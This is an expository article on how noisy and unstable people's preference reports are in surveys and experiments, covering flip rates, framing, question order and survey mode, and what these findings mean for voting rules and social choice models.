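# How Noisy and Unstable Preference Reports Are, and What That Means for Models of Voting

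## What is a voting input, and what does it mean to call one noisy?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' separate opinions into one decision. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet founded it in eighteenth-century France, arguing over who should win when voters rank more than two candidates, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern mathematical form around 1950. The theory starts from what voters put on their ballots. Survey researchers, working mostly apart from the theorists, have found that similar reports of preference are unstable. People who answer the same question twice often give different answers, and small changes in wording or layout shift answers further. How much this matters for the theory depends on the way the answers change, and a small election is enough to show the different kinds of change.

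### An election with three candidates

Suppose 21 people must choose among candidates A, B and C. Each writes down a ranking, an order from best to worst without ties. The collection of all their rankings is called a profile. The profile below comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
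| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A voting rule is a procedure that turns a profile into a winner or a set of tied winners. Under plurality, the candidate with the most first places wins. Under the Borda rule, each voter gives two points to the candidate in first place, one to the candidate in second and none to the last, and the candidate with the most points wins. Under veto, the candidate with the fewest last places wins. Majority comparison counts, for each pair of candidates, how many voters place one above the other. A candidate who beats every rival is a Condorcet winner.

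| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality (first places) | 8 | 7 | 6 | A |
| Borda (points) | 16 | 21 | 26 | C |
| Veto (last places) | 13 | 7 | 1 | C |
| Majority comparison (rivals beaten) | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |

So A wins under plurality even though 13 of the 21 voters rank A last and A loses head-to-head to both B and C, by 13 votes to 8 each time. Each of the four rules is a reasonable way to read the same ballots. To choose among them, theorists use axioms, which are properties that a voting rule ought to have, stated as conditions on profiles and winners. Anonymity requires that the winner stay the same when voters trade ballots. Neutrality requires that the rule treat candidates alike, so that if every voter swaps A and B on their ballot, A and B swap places in the result. Condorcet consistency requires that the rule elect the Condorcet winner whenever there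 is one, and the 21 ballots above show that plurality fails this axiom.

*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, 2022) describes the classical approach, in which a rule satisfies an axiom only if the condition holds on every possible profile, so a single counterexample counts as a violation, however contrived it is. This strict standard makes impossibility results easy to find. Suppose one voter ranks A over B, another ranks B over A, and a rule picks A. If both voters swap the two names on their ballots, neutrality requires B to win. But the new profile still has one ballot of each kind, so anonymity requires A to win again. No rule can therefore satisfy both axioms and always produce a single winner. Arrow's theorem, the famous result of this type, shows that no method of building a collective ranking of three or more options can accept every profile,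 always yield a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options by the voters' views of those two alone, and have no dictator.

Majority comparison, for its part, can fail to produce a winner at all. Condorcet found the standard case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out with three equal blocks of voters:

| Block | Best | Middle | Worst |
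| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the voters rank A above B (the top and bottom rows of the table), two thirds rank B above C, and two thirds rank C above A. Each voter ranks the candidates in a consistent order, but the majority preference is circular. Such a profile is called a Condorcet cycle. The other rules, plurality, Borda and veto, all produce a three-way tie because each candidate appears once in each column.

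### The preference and the report

So far we have treated the ranking on the ballot and the ranking in the voter's head as the same thing. The *Voting Methods* entry separates them, noting that ballots are meant to reflect some aspect of the voters' opinions and that theorists commonly assume a ranking expresses the voter's real order of preference. A preference report is what a person says or marks when asked what they prefer, and reports are all that a voting rule receives. The elicitation is the procedure for obtaining a report, including the wording, the order of the options, the layout and the answer format.

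A voter may deliberately report something other than their preference. For example, someone who prefers C may vote for B to keep A from winning. Such strategic voting has a large literature and differs from noise, which concerns voters who are trying to report what they think.

Nora is one of the six voters who rank C first, B second and A last. The election organiser loses the ballots and asks everybody to vote again a week later. This time Nora writes B, C, A.

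Perhaps Nora still prefers C, but the choice between C and B was close and she was distracted, so she put B first. If she could repeat the afternoon, she might well put C first. This is random error, a deviation that varies by chance from person to person and each time a person is asked. Her distraction has nothing to do with what the other twenty voters write.

Or perhaps the organiser printed new ballot papers with B's name at the top of the list instead of C's. Some voters who can hardly choose between two candidates lean towards the name they read first, so Nora and others now lean towards B. This is a systematic shift, meaning that many people's reports change in the same direction.

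Or Nora learned during the week that C had been padding expense claims, and she now prefers B. Both of her ballots were accurate when she filled them in, so the difference between them is a real change of mind, and a good voting rule ought to respond to it.

The paper record is identical in all three cases. Nora's new ballot changes the result under plurality, where it raises B to 8 first places and a tie with A. C still wins under Borda, veto and majority comparison.

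Telling the three apart takes a study designed to do so. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, the political scientists Jenke and King (2026) treat a person's preference as fixed and unobserved, and the answer each time the question is asked as a separate quantity. They require "no material change" between the askings, meaning that nothing has happened that would give the person a reason to answer differently. This excludes Nora's news about the expense claims. To meet the condition, they ask the same question twice within one survey, a few moments apart, with similar questions in between so that people do not notice the repeat. The flip rate, which is the share of people who answer the same two-option question differently the second time, is about a quarter.

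A flip rate is a poor measure of systematic shifts, however. Jenke and King give the example of adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion. This may greatly increase the number of pro-life answers, but it does so both times the question is asked, so they would not expect the flip rate to change. To detect the shift, a researcher has to give different people different wordings on the same day and compare the totals. The two kinds of study measure different things, so neither can replace the other.

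*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, explains the same asymmetry with targets at a shooting range. One team's shots land in a tight cluster away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent, and another team's shots scatter all around it. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, you can still see the scatter, but you can't tell whether a tight cluster is on target. Survey researchers are always in this position because they cannot look up what a respondent really prefers. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count it as noise when two judges decide similar asylum cases differently, because the judges are supposed to agree. Voters have their own preferences, and elections exist to collect those differences, so here only variation within the same voter, between one asking and another, counts as noise.

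### What cancels in a large electorate

Suppose that in a contest between two candidates, B and C, every voter has the same small chance of marking the wrong name, and that these slips are independent, so whether one voter slips has no bearing on whether another does. Some of B's supporters then mark C, and some of C's supporters mark B. In a small committee, most of the slips could by chance favor one candidate. Among millions of voters that hardly ever happens, because the number of slips in each direction is close to its expected value and most of them offset one another. The larger camp loses a few more votes than it gains because it has more people who can slip, so its lead narrows. But the lead does not change hands unless the race was nearly tied or the chance of a slip was close to one half.

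A systematic shift, unlike random error, does not cancel out as the electorate grows. If the ballot's layout draws a small share of voters towards B, a larger electorate means more voters drawn to B, with no opposite shift to offset them.

Political scientists have argued over this contrast for decades. According to Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro concluded in 1992 that collective opinion is stable and meaningful because it compensates for the erratic opinions of individuals. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006) that voters tend to make the same mistakes, which then compound. In one survey he cites, 41% of Americans placed foreign aid among the two biggest items in the federal budget, while 14% placed Social Security there. Caplan's evidence concerns beliefs about the economy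 and does not show that people mark their ballots wrongly, but the same logic applies. The argument that errors cancel out depends on the errors being independent, and that assumption must be checked for each kind of error.

Condorcet's jury theorem also assumes that jurors err independently. If they do, and each is more likely than not to be right, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. When jurors copy a handful of opinion leaders, the majority is no more reliable than a small group would be, however many people vote.

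A cause such as distraction or ballot order can produce either random error or a systematic shift, depending on whether different voters' errors tend to go in the same direction. The design of the elicitation partly decides this. Voters lean towards the name at the top of the ballot, which favours one candidate systematically when every ballot has the same order. If the organiser shuffles the names afresh for each ballot, Nora's may favour B and her neighbour's C, and the leanings largely offset one another.

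Independent errors do not guarantee the right winner either when there are three candidates. Suppose a huge electorate has the same proportions as the 21 ballots, and each voter has some chance of swapping first and second place. Most of A's supporters and all of B's rank C second, so their slips give C first-place votes, while slips by C's own supporters go only to B. Once the chance of a swap passes one in eight, C overtakes A and wins under plurality, although no voter was under any pressure towards C. In a large electorate, random variation averages out, but the average effect of the errors remains, and it depends on the profile and the rule.

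### The profile as given or as disturbed

Classical social choice theory takes the profile as given and studies what a rule should do with it. Some recent theorists also model how the profile arises. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, starts from voters' "ground truth" preferences, chosen to be as troublesome as possible, and randomly disturbs each one before the rule is applied. Under conditions of this kind, some paradoxes nearly disappear as the electorate grows, while others persist. Xia allows the underlying preferences of different voters to be related in any way, but the disturbances must be independent.

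Whether a model treats rankings as exact or noisy reflections of voters' values can reverse which voting rule looks better. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) studies how much total welfare a rule can lose in the worst case. If voters rank candidates exactly by how much they value them, plurality has the best guarantee of any rule that does not use chance, and Borda has none. If rankings are noisy, Borda's worst case no longer depends on the number of candidates, while plurality's gets worse as candidates are added, up to a limit set by the amount of noise.

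Flanigan and her co-authors justify the extra step by citing evidence that people's preferences are "susceptible to small shocks", both in daily life and during elicitation. A shock in daily life may be a real change of mind, in which case the new ranking is the correct input. A shock during elicitation may be Nora's wandering attention, which fits the models, or a ballot layout that moves thousands of voters together, which violates their central assumption. The evidence therefore has to show how much of the change in reports is independent from voter to voter and how much is shared.

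## How often do people answer the same question differently?

The most direct way to observe random error is to ask the same people the same question twice and count how many change their answer. Jenke and King set three conditions for a clean measurement. Nothing material must change between the two askings. Respondents must not remember the first asking or the answer they gave, since they might repeat it to be consistent. And if some people drop out, they must be as steady in their answers as those who stay.

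All three conditions are hard to meet at once. A gap of months gives people time to forget their first answer, but also time to change their minds for good reasons. A gap of minutes rules out news, but people may remember what they said. For most of the history of survey research, investigators chose the long gap and used panels, which survey the same people again weeks, months or years later. Some people drop out of panels, and if those who stay change their answers less often than those who leave, the measured flip rate is too low.

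### Repeating a question within one survey

Jenke and King repeat a question after a short gap and use a type of question that is hard to remember. In a conjoint question, respondents see two invented candidates side by side, each described by a list of attributes with randomly drawn values, and say which one they would vote for. One of their examples lists thirteen attributes for each of two candidates for the US House of Representatives. One candidate is a 52-year-old Hispanic Republican with a 70% favorability rating and twelve years in office, and the other is a 60-year-old Asian American Democrat with a 34% rating and four years in office. The other attributes include abortion, immigration, the deficit, national security and family life. After choosing, the respondent answers questions about several more pairs, called distractors, and then sees the original pair again, usually with the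 left and right candidates swapped.

Nobody can learn anything new about an invented candidate in those few minutes, and hardly anyone drops out partway through a short survey. Memory is harder to rule out. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), whose design Jenke and King built on, invited people in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* to explain their choices in their own words. None of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing the same question twice, though some may have noticed without saying so. Jenke and King (2026), in their *Supplementary Appendix*, asked 106 people directly whether they had seen the candidates before and which one they had preferred. Those who claimed to remember recalled their earlier choice no more accurately than those who said they did not. In a survey of 208 people, the number of distractors, from zero to three, also made no detectable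 difference, though a sample that small could have missed a modest one.

Jenke and King ran 53 surveys over three years on several online platforms. On average, 23.0% of respondents gave a different answer when asked the same question again. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, the figure would have been 50%.

The rate is similar for subjects other than political candidates. Clayton and colleagues re-ran eight published conjoint studies with 3,289 new respondents, on subjects including housing developments, climate agreements and immigrants as well as candidates. Across the studies, 73.0% to 80.7% of people made the same choice both times they were asked the same question, so 19% to 27% switched.

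Automated respondents, a reasonable concern in online surveys, don't seem to be inflating the flip rate either. Jenke and King had the language model Claude play 1,500 respondents matched to their human sample, and its answers were much steadier than the humans', so bots of that kind would lower the rate.

To compare with the past, Jenke and King used the 1948 Elmira study, the earliest adequately documented panel survey they could find. They looked at how often people reported different vote choices in two interviews a month apart. Because some people missed an interview, they computed bounds wide enough to cover any answers the missing people might have given. These put the flip rate between 11% and 33%, with a midpoint of 22%. Jenke and King conclude that the rate has barely changed in three-quarters of a century. That may be right, but the Elmira evidence is limited. The bounds are also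 consistent with a rate half as high as today's, and they account only for dropout. Voters can change their minds in a month, and those changes also count as flips.

### What the rate depends on

The 23% figure describes people choosing between two unfamiliar bundles of attributes, and other questions give very different results. In a survey of 3,521 people, Jenke and King asked each of ten groups one ordinary survey question, then a block of candidate pairs and other items, then the ordinary question again. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender. The candidate pairs had a flip rate of about 26%. Answers changed most on whether the government should regulate business more toughly to protect the environment, with 53% of people choosing a different number on a 1-to-7 scale the second time. More people changed their answers to questions that took longer to answer on average.

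On a seven-point scale, someone who clicked at random would change their answer six times out of seven, so a 53% rate of change is lower than chance would produce. Any move counts as a change, whether from 4 to 5 or from 1 to 7. Strictly speaking, the term "flip rate" applies only to questions with two options, where random clicking would change the answer half the time.

People answer plain questions about politics much more consistently than conjoint questions. Clayton and colleagues gave the same people both kinds, covering the same content, and repeated the survey about a week later. On the conjoint questions, people chose the same candidate 79.5% of the time. On plain questions about party and policy, between 86.7% and 97.4% gave the same answer, so roughly 3% to 13% changed theirs. Some of this consistency may come from memory, since a one-line question is easier to recall than a table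 of attributes. The gap still matters for elections, because a voter who knows the parties and has one box to tick is more like someone answering a plain question, while a voter comparing several unknown candidates for a local office has a task closer to a conjoint question.

In two studies, many people flipped even when the options were clearly distinct. Jenke and King surveyed 506 people and counted how many of six attributes the candidates shared. Flips were more common when the candidates were more alike, but about 20% of people flipped even when the candidates differed on all six, including party. Clayton and colleagues found no systematic effect of similarity in their own experiments, which is hard to reconcile with Jenke and King's result.

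Respondents who spent about two seconds on a candidate pair flipped about half the time, as often as if they had chosen at random. The rate dropped quickly among people who took longer and levelled off near 22% from about ten seconds onward. People who rush may be careless in other ways, so Jenke and King also ran an experiment that assigned time limits at random. The flip rate was about 50% with a two-second limit and 26% with a six-second limit, which shows that haste itself produces flips. But haste cannot account for most of the flips in an ordinary survey, because the rate stays near 22% even among people who take their time.

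Flip rates also differ between people. Respondents over 60 flipped about 40% less often than those aged 18 to 25, a difference of 11 percentage points. The flip rate was 21% among people who said they had not been preoccupied with worries about family, work or money just before the survey, and 13 points higher among those who said they had been very preoccupied.

### Panels and gambles

The older panel studies give less tidy numbers because they used longer gaps and more answer options. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) uses two questions that the National Election Studies, a long-running American survey, asked the same people in January and June of 1980. One asked whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia or whether that would be a mistake. People answered on a seven-point scale, which Zaller and Feldman reduced to "cooperate", "middle"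 and "tougher", plus a category for the unsure. Each cell below shows the percentage of all respondents who gave that combination of January and June answers.

| Answer in January | Cooperate in June | Middle in June | Tougher in June | Unsure in June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 25 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Middle | 8 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Tougher | 8 | 5 | 17 | 3 |
| Unsure | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

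Only 50% of the sample, the people on the diagonal, gave the same answer twice. Across their examples, Zaller and Feldman put the figure at 45% to 55%, and about 30% would have matched by chance alone. Chance matches are this common because some answers are popular. If 41% of people say "cooperate" in January and 43% say so in June, many will say it both times even if their two answers are unrelated.

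Half of the respondents changed category, far more than 23%, but most of the changes involved the middle or unsure category. Only 13% switched between "cooperate" and "tougher" (the 8 and the 5 in the corners of the table), or about 24% of those who took a side both times. The equivalent rate for the question on cutting government services is about 20%. These rates are close to what Jenke and King found with a gap of a few minutes. The comparison is rough, since it mixes different questions and leaves out everyone without a clear position. Even so, if most flips came from people gradually changing their minds, six months ought to have produced many more flips than a few minutes did.

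A vague scale could explain some of the movement in panels, because a person with a settled view may not know whether it counts as a 3 or a 4. Choices between gambles remove that problem, since numbers define the options completely. In *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, Camerer (1989) gave business students at Wharton thirteen pairs of gambles, twelve different and one repeated, in random order with one pair to a page. One pair was a choice between a 60% chance of winning $5 and a gamble with a 10% chance of $10 and a 40% chance of $5, both of which pay $3 on average.

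When 348 students faced the same choice between gambles twice, 31.6% chose differently the second time. Camerer calls this rate "distressingly close" to the 50% expected from random choice, and he cites a similar rate, 26.5%, from an experiment by Starmer and Sugden. Students who knew they would actually play one of the gambles changed their answers as often as students who received a flat $2.

Camerer's data also show the effect of memory. When the repeat came right after the original, only 13.3% of students flipped, though this group had just 30 students. When at most three other pairs came between, 24.1% did. Those figures imply a rate of about 35% for students with a longer gap. People who remember their earlier answer tend to stick to it, so studies that don't prevent this will make preferences look steadier than they are. Distractors hardly mattered in Jenke and King's survey, probably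 because two candidates with a dozen attributes each are harder to remember than two gambles.

Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, repeated gamble choices on a larger scale, asking 100 pairwise questions on two separate occasions to compare theories of how people choose under risk. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, cite the experiments of Camerer and of Orme and Hey as evidence that human choices are "inherently noisy" even in ideal conditions, where the options are precise and the setting is controlled. But Camerer's experiment was also demanding, because many of his pairs offered the same average payoff and students could not say that they liked both gambles equally. Some of the flips must therefore come from people who had no reason to prefer either one.

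### From a flip rate to an error rate

A flip rate measures how often two answers to the same question disagree. Models of voting use the chance that a single answer differs from what the person would usually say, which takes a little algebra to derive from the flip rate.

Suppose that Nora has a usual answer to a two-option question and gives it with probability p each time. Suppose also that a slip on one occasion makes a slip on the other neither more nor less likely. Her answers differ if she gives her usual answer first and the other one second, which happens with probability p(1 − p). They also differ if she slips first and gives her usual answer second, which has the same probability. Adding the two gives

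flip rate = 2p(1 − p).

If p is 1, Nora never flips. If p is 0.9, she flips 18% of the time. If p is 0.5, she answers at random and flips 50% of the time, which is the maximum. When errors are rare, the flip rate is nearly twice the error rate, because she can make an error on either occasion.

Clayton and colleagues use the same relationship in reverse. Solving for the chance of an error, 1 − p, gives

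error rate = (1 − √(1 − 2 × flip rate)) / 2.

A flip rate of 25% then corresponds to an error rate of about 15%, and Jenke and King's 23% corresponds to about 13%. But the conversion is exact only if everyone has the same chance of error, and a very different population would also produce a 23% flip rate.

A uniform population, in which every person gives the usual answer 87% of the time and errs 13% of the time, would have a flip rate of 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 23%. A mixed population, in which 54% of people never err and 46% toss a coin each time they are asked, would have the same flip rate. The steady people never flip and the coin tossers flip half the time, so the rate is 0.46 × 0.5, or 23%.

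In the uniform population, 13% of answers depart from the person's usual answer. Coin tossers have no usual answer, but if we suppose that they have preferences that don't affect their answers, half of their answers are wrong, and so are 23% of all answers in the mixed population. If everyone's chance of an error is at most one half, a flip rate of 23% is compatible with any average error rate from 13% to 23%, depending on how unequally the errors are spread across people.

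The difference would affect the margin in an election. Suppose 60% of the electorate really prefer B to C, and the coin tossers' preferences split the same way as everyone else's. B gets about 57% of the vote in the uniform population and about 55% in the mixed one. B wins in both, but the true lead of 20 points shrinks to about 15 in the uniform population and about 11 in the mixed one.

### Why two askings are not enough

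Asking everybody twice produces only two useful numbers, the share of answers that favour B and the share of people who flip. Unless opinion is very lopsided, both populations can produce the same share for B and the same 23% flip rate. A larger sample does not help tell them apart, because it only makes the same two numbers more precise.

Asking a third time does little to distinguish the uniform population from the mixed one, because the same proportion of people in each would give the same answer all three times. If a person chooses one of the two answers with probability p each time, the chance of three matching answers is p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p), which is one minus 1.5 times the person's flip rate. In any population with an average flip rate of 23%, this averages 65.5%.

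The two populations can still differ in the share of waverers, people who split their three answers two to one, who lean towards B. Suppose 60% of all answers favour B. In the uniform population, most waverers have a settled leaning and slipped once, and 60% of waverers give B the majority of their answers. In the mixed population, every waverer is equally likely to give either answer each time, so only half give B the majority. This test fails if opinion is evenly divided, because then half of the waverers lean towards B in both populations.

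With a fourth asking the populations come apart even when opinion is evenly divided:

| Answers over four askings | Uniform population | Mixed population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four the same | 57% | 60% |
| Three to one | 35% | 23% |
| Two to two | 8% | 17% |

Someone who errs 13% of the time will seldom err in exactly two askings out of four, while someone who answers by coin toss will split evenly quite often. With twenty askings, the difference would be clear for each individual. People in the uniform population would give their usual answer about seventeen times, while the mixed population would divide into people who never waver and people who split about ten and ten. But people would notice being asked the same question twenty times, so researchers have to disguise the repeats or spread them over time, which brings back the problems of memory and changes of mind.

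Asking people the same question three or more times also helps to separate random error from real change. Someone who has changed her mind tends to keep giving the new answer, while someone who answered in error tends to go back to the old one. With only two interviews, the two cases look identical, as Zaller and Feldman note about their 1980 data. They rely on Feldman's earlier work on panels with three and five waves, which suggests that almost all the instability in such surveys is random.

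In Jenke and King's basic design, people answer the question only twice, so we cannot tell from the 23% how errors are spread across people. The uniform population is too simple, because in their data the young change their answers more often than the old, and the very preoccupied more often than the calm. The mixed population is also too simple if the coin tossers are a fixed type of person, because the same survey takers who waver over candidates are almost perfectly steady about their gender, and people are steadier about plain political questions than about candidate profiles. A model that gives every voter the same chance of error on every comparison can be set to reproduce the 23%, but so can many models with quite different voters.

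## How far do wording, framing and survey method move answers?

Studies of wording give random halves of a sample different versions of a question and compare the totals, because a flip rate cannot measure the effect of wording. The halves differ only by chance, and these differences shrink as the sample grows, so a large gap between the totals must come from the difference between the versions.

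Random error cannot open such a gap by itself. Suppose a share s of people really favour an option and everyone has the same chance e of reporting the opposite. The share who report favouring it is then

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e,

which is the same in both halves. If one version is more confusing, e is larger for that version and its total lies closer to 50%. But as long as e stays below one half, a majority for the option cannot turn into a majority against it.

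### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that an unusual disease is expected to kill 600 people in the United States and that the government must choose between two programmes. Each student saw one of two versions of the problem.

| Version | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the sure programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
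| "Saved" (152 students) | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| "Die" (155 students) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

The programmes are the same in both versions, since saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die. Yet a large majority chose the sure programme in one version and a large majority chose the gamble in the other. The gap was 50 points, while chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 11 points between groups this small. This implies that at least half of these students would have chosen differently if they had seen the other version.

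Later experiments have mostly found the same effect, but smaller. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated thirteen psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the disease problem was among those that held up. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that the effect in that project was between 53% and 67% of the original. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* gives a similar estimate. It cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, with a result equivalent to about 65% choosing the sure programme in one version and 35% in the other. That 30-point gap is still very large by the standards of public opinion.

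People who have seen the problem before seem just as susceptible to its framing. *Online panels in social science research* reports that 73.7% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose the sure programme in the "saved" version, compared with 41.0% in the "die" version. About a quarter of the workers said they had seen the problem before, and the effect was no weaker among that quarter.

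Gaines's own replication failed. In autumn 2020 he asked 1,000 Americans to choose a policy for loosening COVID restrictions in their state, with 600 deaths a week at stake. The gap between the versions was only about 5 points and could have been chance. One possible explanation is that months of real debate had made people think harder about such choices. But Gaines also compared his result with eleven other estimates from 2020, and most were at least as large as the one Klein and colleagues had found, though none matched the original. His different wording may also have mattered. The "saved" version described saving 200 "of those 600 people", which makes it easier to work out that the other 400 die.

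### What prospect theory predicts

Kahneman and Tversky had published a theory in 1979 that accounts for the direction of the shift. They called it prospect theory and offered it as a description of how people choose between risky options, in place of expected utility theory, in which a person weighs the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. For a gamble that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing, its value in prospect theory is

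w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y).

The function v gives the value of an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, not as total wealth, and w gives the weight that a probability receives. The curve of v flattens with distance from the reference point in both directions, so the difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, so losing a sum hurts more than winning it pleases. The function w gives small probabilities more weight than their actual values and moderate and large ones less.

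In the disease problem, suppose for illustration that the value of a gain is its square root and the value of a loss is minus the square root of its size. In the "saved" version people take 600 deaths as the reference point, so survivors count as gains. Saving 200 for certain is worth √200, or about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the sure programme has the higher value. In the "die" version the reference point is that nobody dies, so deaths count as losses. Losing 400 for certain has a value of −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 has a value of about −16.3, so the gamble has the higher value. The steeper slope for losses would multiply both of these figures by the same number, so the gamble would still have the higher value. The underweighting of moderate probabilities makes each preference stronger.

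Prospect theory therefore describes predictable departures from expected utility theory, because it fixes in advance which way the answers will move when the reference point changes. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows how large and one-sided such departures can be. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

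When choosing among the four possible combinations, 73% of people picked the sure gain with the risky loss, and 3% picked the risky gain with the sure loss. The popular combination is worse in total, with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, compared with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750 for the unpopular one. When Tversky and Kahneman described the totals to another 86 people, all of them chose the better combination. In a version with smaller amounts, where one participant in ten would play for real money, 60% still chose the worse combination and 6% the better one.

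Framing does not shift everyone's answers. Tversky and Kahneman note that the theory describes some individuals poorly, and 22% of students in the "die" version of the disease problem still chose the sure programme. Answers also vary when the wording stays the same. In Camerer's experiment with gambles, nearly a third of students changed their answer when the same question was repeated. A single answer to a question about risk can therefore reflect both a bias common to many people and random error.

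### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

The answer format can reverse a person's order of preference even when the options are described in the same way. Take two gambles with the same average payoff, one offering an 80% chance of $4 and the other a 10% chance of $32. A survey can ask people to choose one, or to state the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who prefers the likely small prize ought to ask a higher price for it. But the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that many people choose the likely small prize and put a higher price on the unlikely large one. Psychologists call this preference reversal.

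Tversky and Kahneman attribute the pattern to anchoring, in which people start from a salient number and adjust too little. When people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win, and $32 is a much higher starting point than $4. When they choose between bets directly, they have no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more.

The reversals persisted when the economists David Grether and Charles Plott used real payoffs in 1979, which counts against the explanation that people were careless because nothing depended on their answers. The direction of the reversals also counts against chance. Most people who reverse choose the safe gamble but put a higher price on the long shot. If choosing and pricing were equally error-prone measures of one underlying preference, the opposite pattern would be just as common.

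In experiments on gambles, choosing and pricing produce different rankings on average, and repeating either procedure would not remove the difference. This complicates the idea that reports are noisy copies of a ranking in the voter's head. Some voting rules need a ranking, while others need a score for each candidate, which is more like pricing. The gamble experiments are a reason to check whether candidates change order between the two kinds of ballot, but they do not show that this happens.

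### Which question comes first

In 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Vice President Al Gore was. Half the sample heard the Clinton question first, and the other half heard the Gore question first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) use the poll to test a model of order effects. The table shows the percentage of people who gave each pair of answers, leaving out those with no opinion.

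| Answers | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to both | 49.0 | 56.3 |
| Yes for Clinton, no for Gore | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| No for Clinton, yes for Gore | 17.7 | 19.9 |
| No to both | 28.9 | 21.3 |

Clinton's honesty rating was 53% when his name came first and 59% when it followed Gore's. Gore's was 76% when his name came first and 67% when it followed Clinton's. Gore's lead was therefore 23 points when comparing answers to the first question and 8 points when comparing answers to the second.

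Adding the two rows where the answers match, "yes to both" and "no to both", gives 77.9% in one question order and 77.6% in the other. The order moved about 7% of people from one matching pair to the other but hardly changed the total. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested whether this total is the same in both orders, using about 70 national surveys with between 651 and 3,006 respondents each, and found strong support for it.

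Wang and Busemeyer had derived the equality before testing it, using the mathematics of quantum theory. They do not suppose that the brain is a quantum computer. They borrow the rule by which one measurement changes what the next one finds. A person's state of opinion is a vector of length one. Answering yes to the Clinton question projects the vector onto one subspace, by an operation P, and answering yes to the Gore question projects it onto another, by an operation Q. A no to either corresponds to 1 − P or 1 − Q. When Clinton comes first, the expression for two yeses is PQP and the expression for two noes is (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P). Doing the same projection twice has the same effect as doing it once, so PP = P, and the sum simplifies to

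PQP + (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) = 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP.

Swapping P and Q doesn't change the right-hand side, so the order can't affect the total share of matching answers, though it can affect the share of each matching pair.

A much simpler mechanism produces the same equality, so the success of this prediction does not establish the quantum model. Suppose some people answer the second question by repeating their first answer, whichever question came first, and everyone else answers each question on its merits. The repeaters always give matching answers, and the order makes no difference to the others, so the total of matching answers is the same in both orders. This mechanism would also shift both men's ratings by the same amount. In the poll the ratings shifted by about 5 and 9 points, but chance could produce that gap between the shifts in a sample of around a thousand.

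Klein and colleagues retested thirteen findings, including another order effect, from the early Cold War. Americans were more willing to let communist reporters work in the United States if they had first been asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters. Having claimed a right for their own side, they found it harder to deny it to the other. The effect held up when the replication asked about North Korea instead of communist countries.

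According to Inside Science, a science news service, researchers usually treat order effects as unwanted statistical noise and limit them by varying the order between groups. The shifts then partly offset one another, as they do when the names are shuffled on each ballot paper.

### Telephone, paper and screen

Pollsters ask questions by telephone, on paper or online, a choice known as the survey mode. *Survey Mode as a Source of Instability in Responses across Surveys* (Dillman and Christian, 2005) describes two ways in which the mode changes answers. First, researchers often reword a question to suit the mode. On the telephone, for example, an interviewer can accept "don't know" without offering it, while a paper form must either print the option or leave it out. Second, even identically worded questions often get different answers, because a person listening to a list has to remember it,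 while a person reading can go back over it. The paper also gives evidence that visual layout alone can change answers.

The answer options can affect responses as much as the question does. In 1985 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people in Germany how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from half an hour or less to over two and a half hours, 16% chose the last option. When they ran from two and a half hours or less to over four and a half, 38% reported watching more than two and a half hours. People seem to have treated the middle of the list as typical and placed themselves near it. Viewing time is a behaviour, not a preference, but voters face the same kind of list when asked to place a party or a policy on a printed scale.

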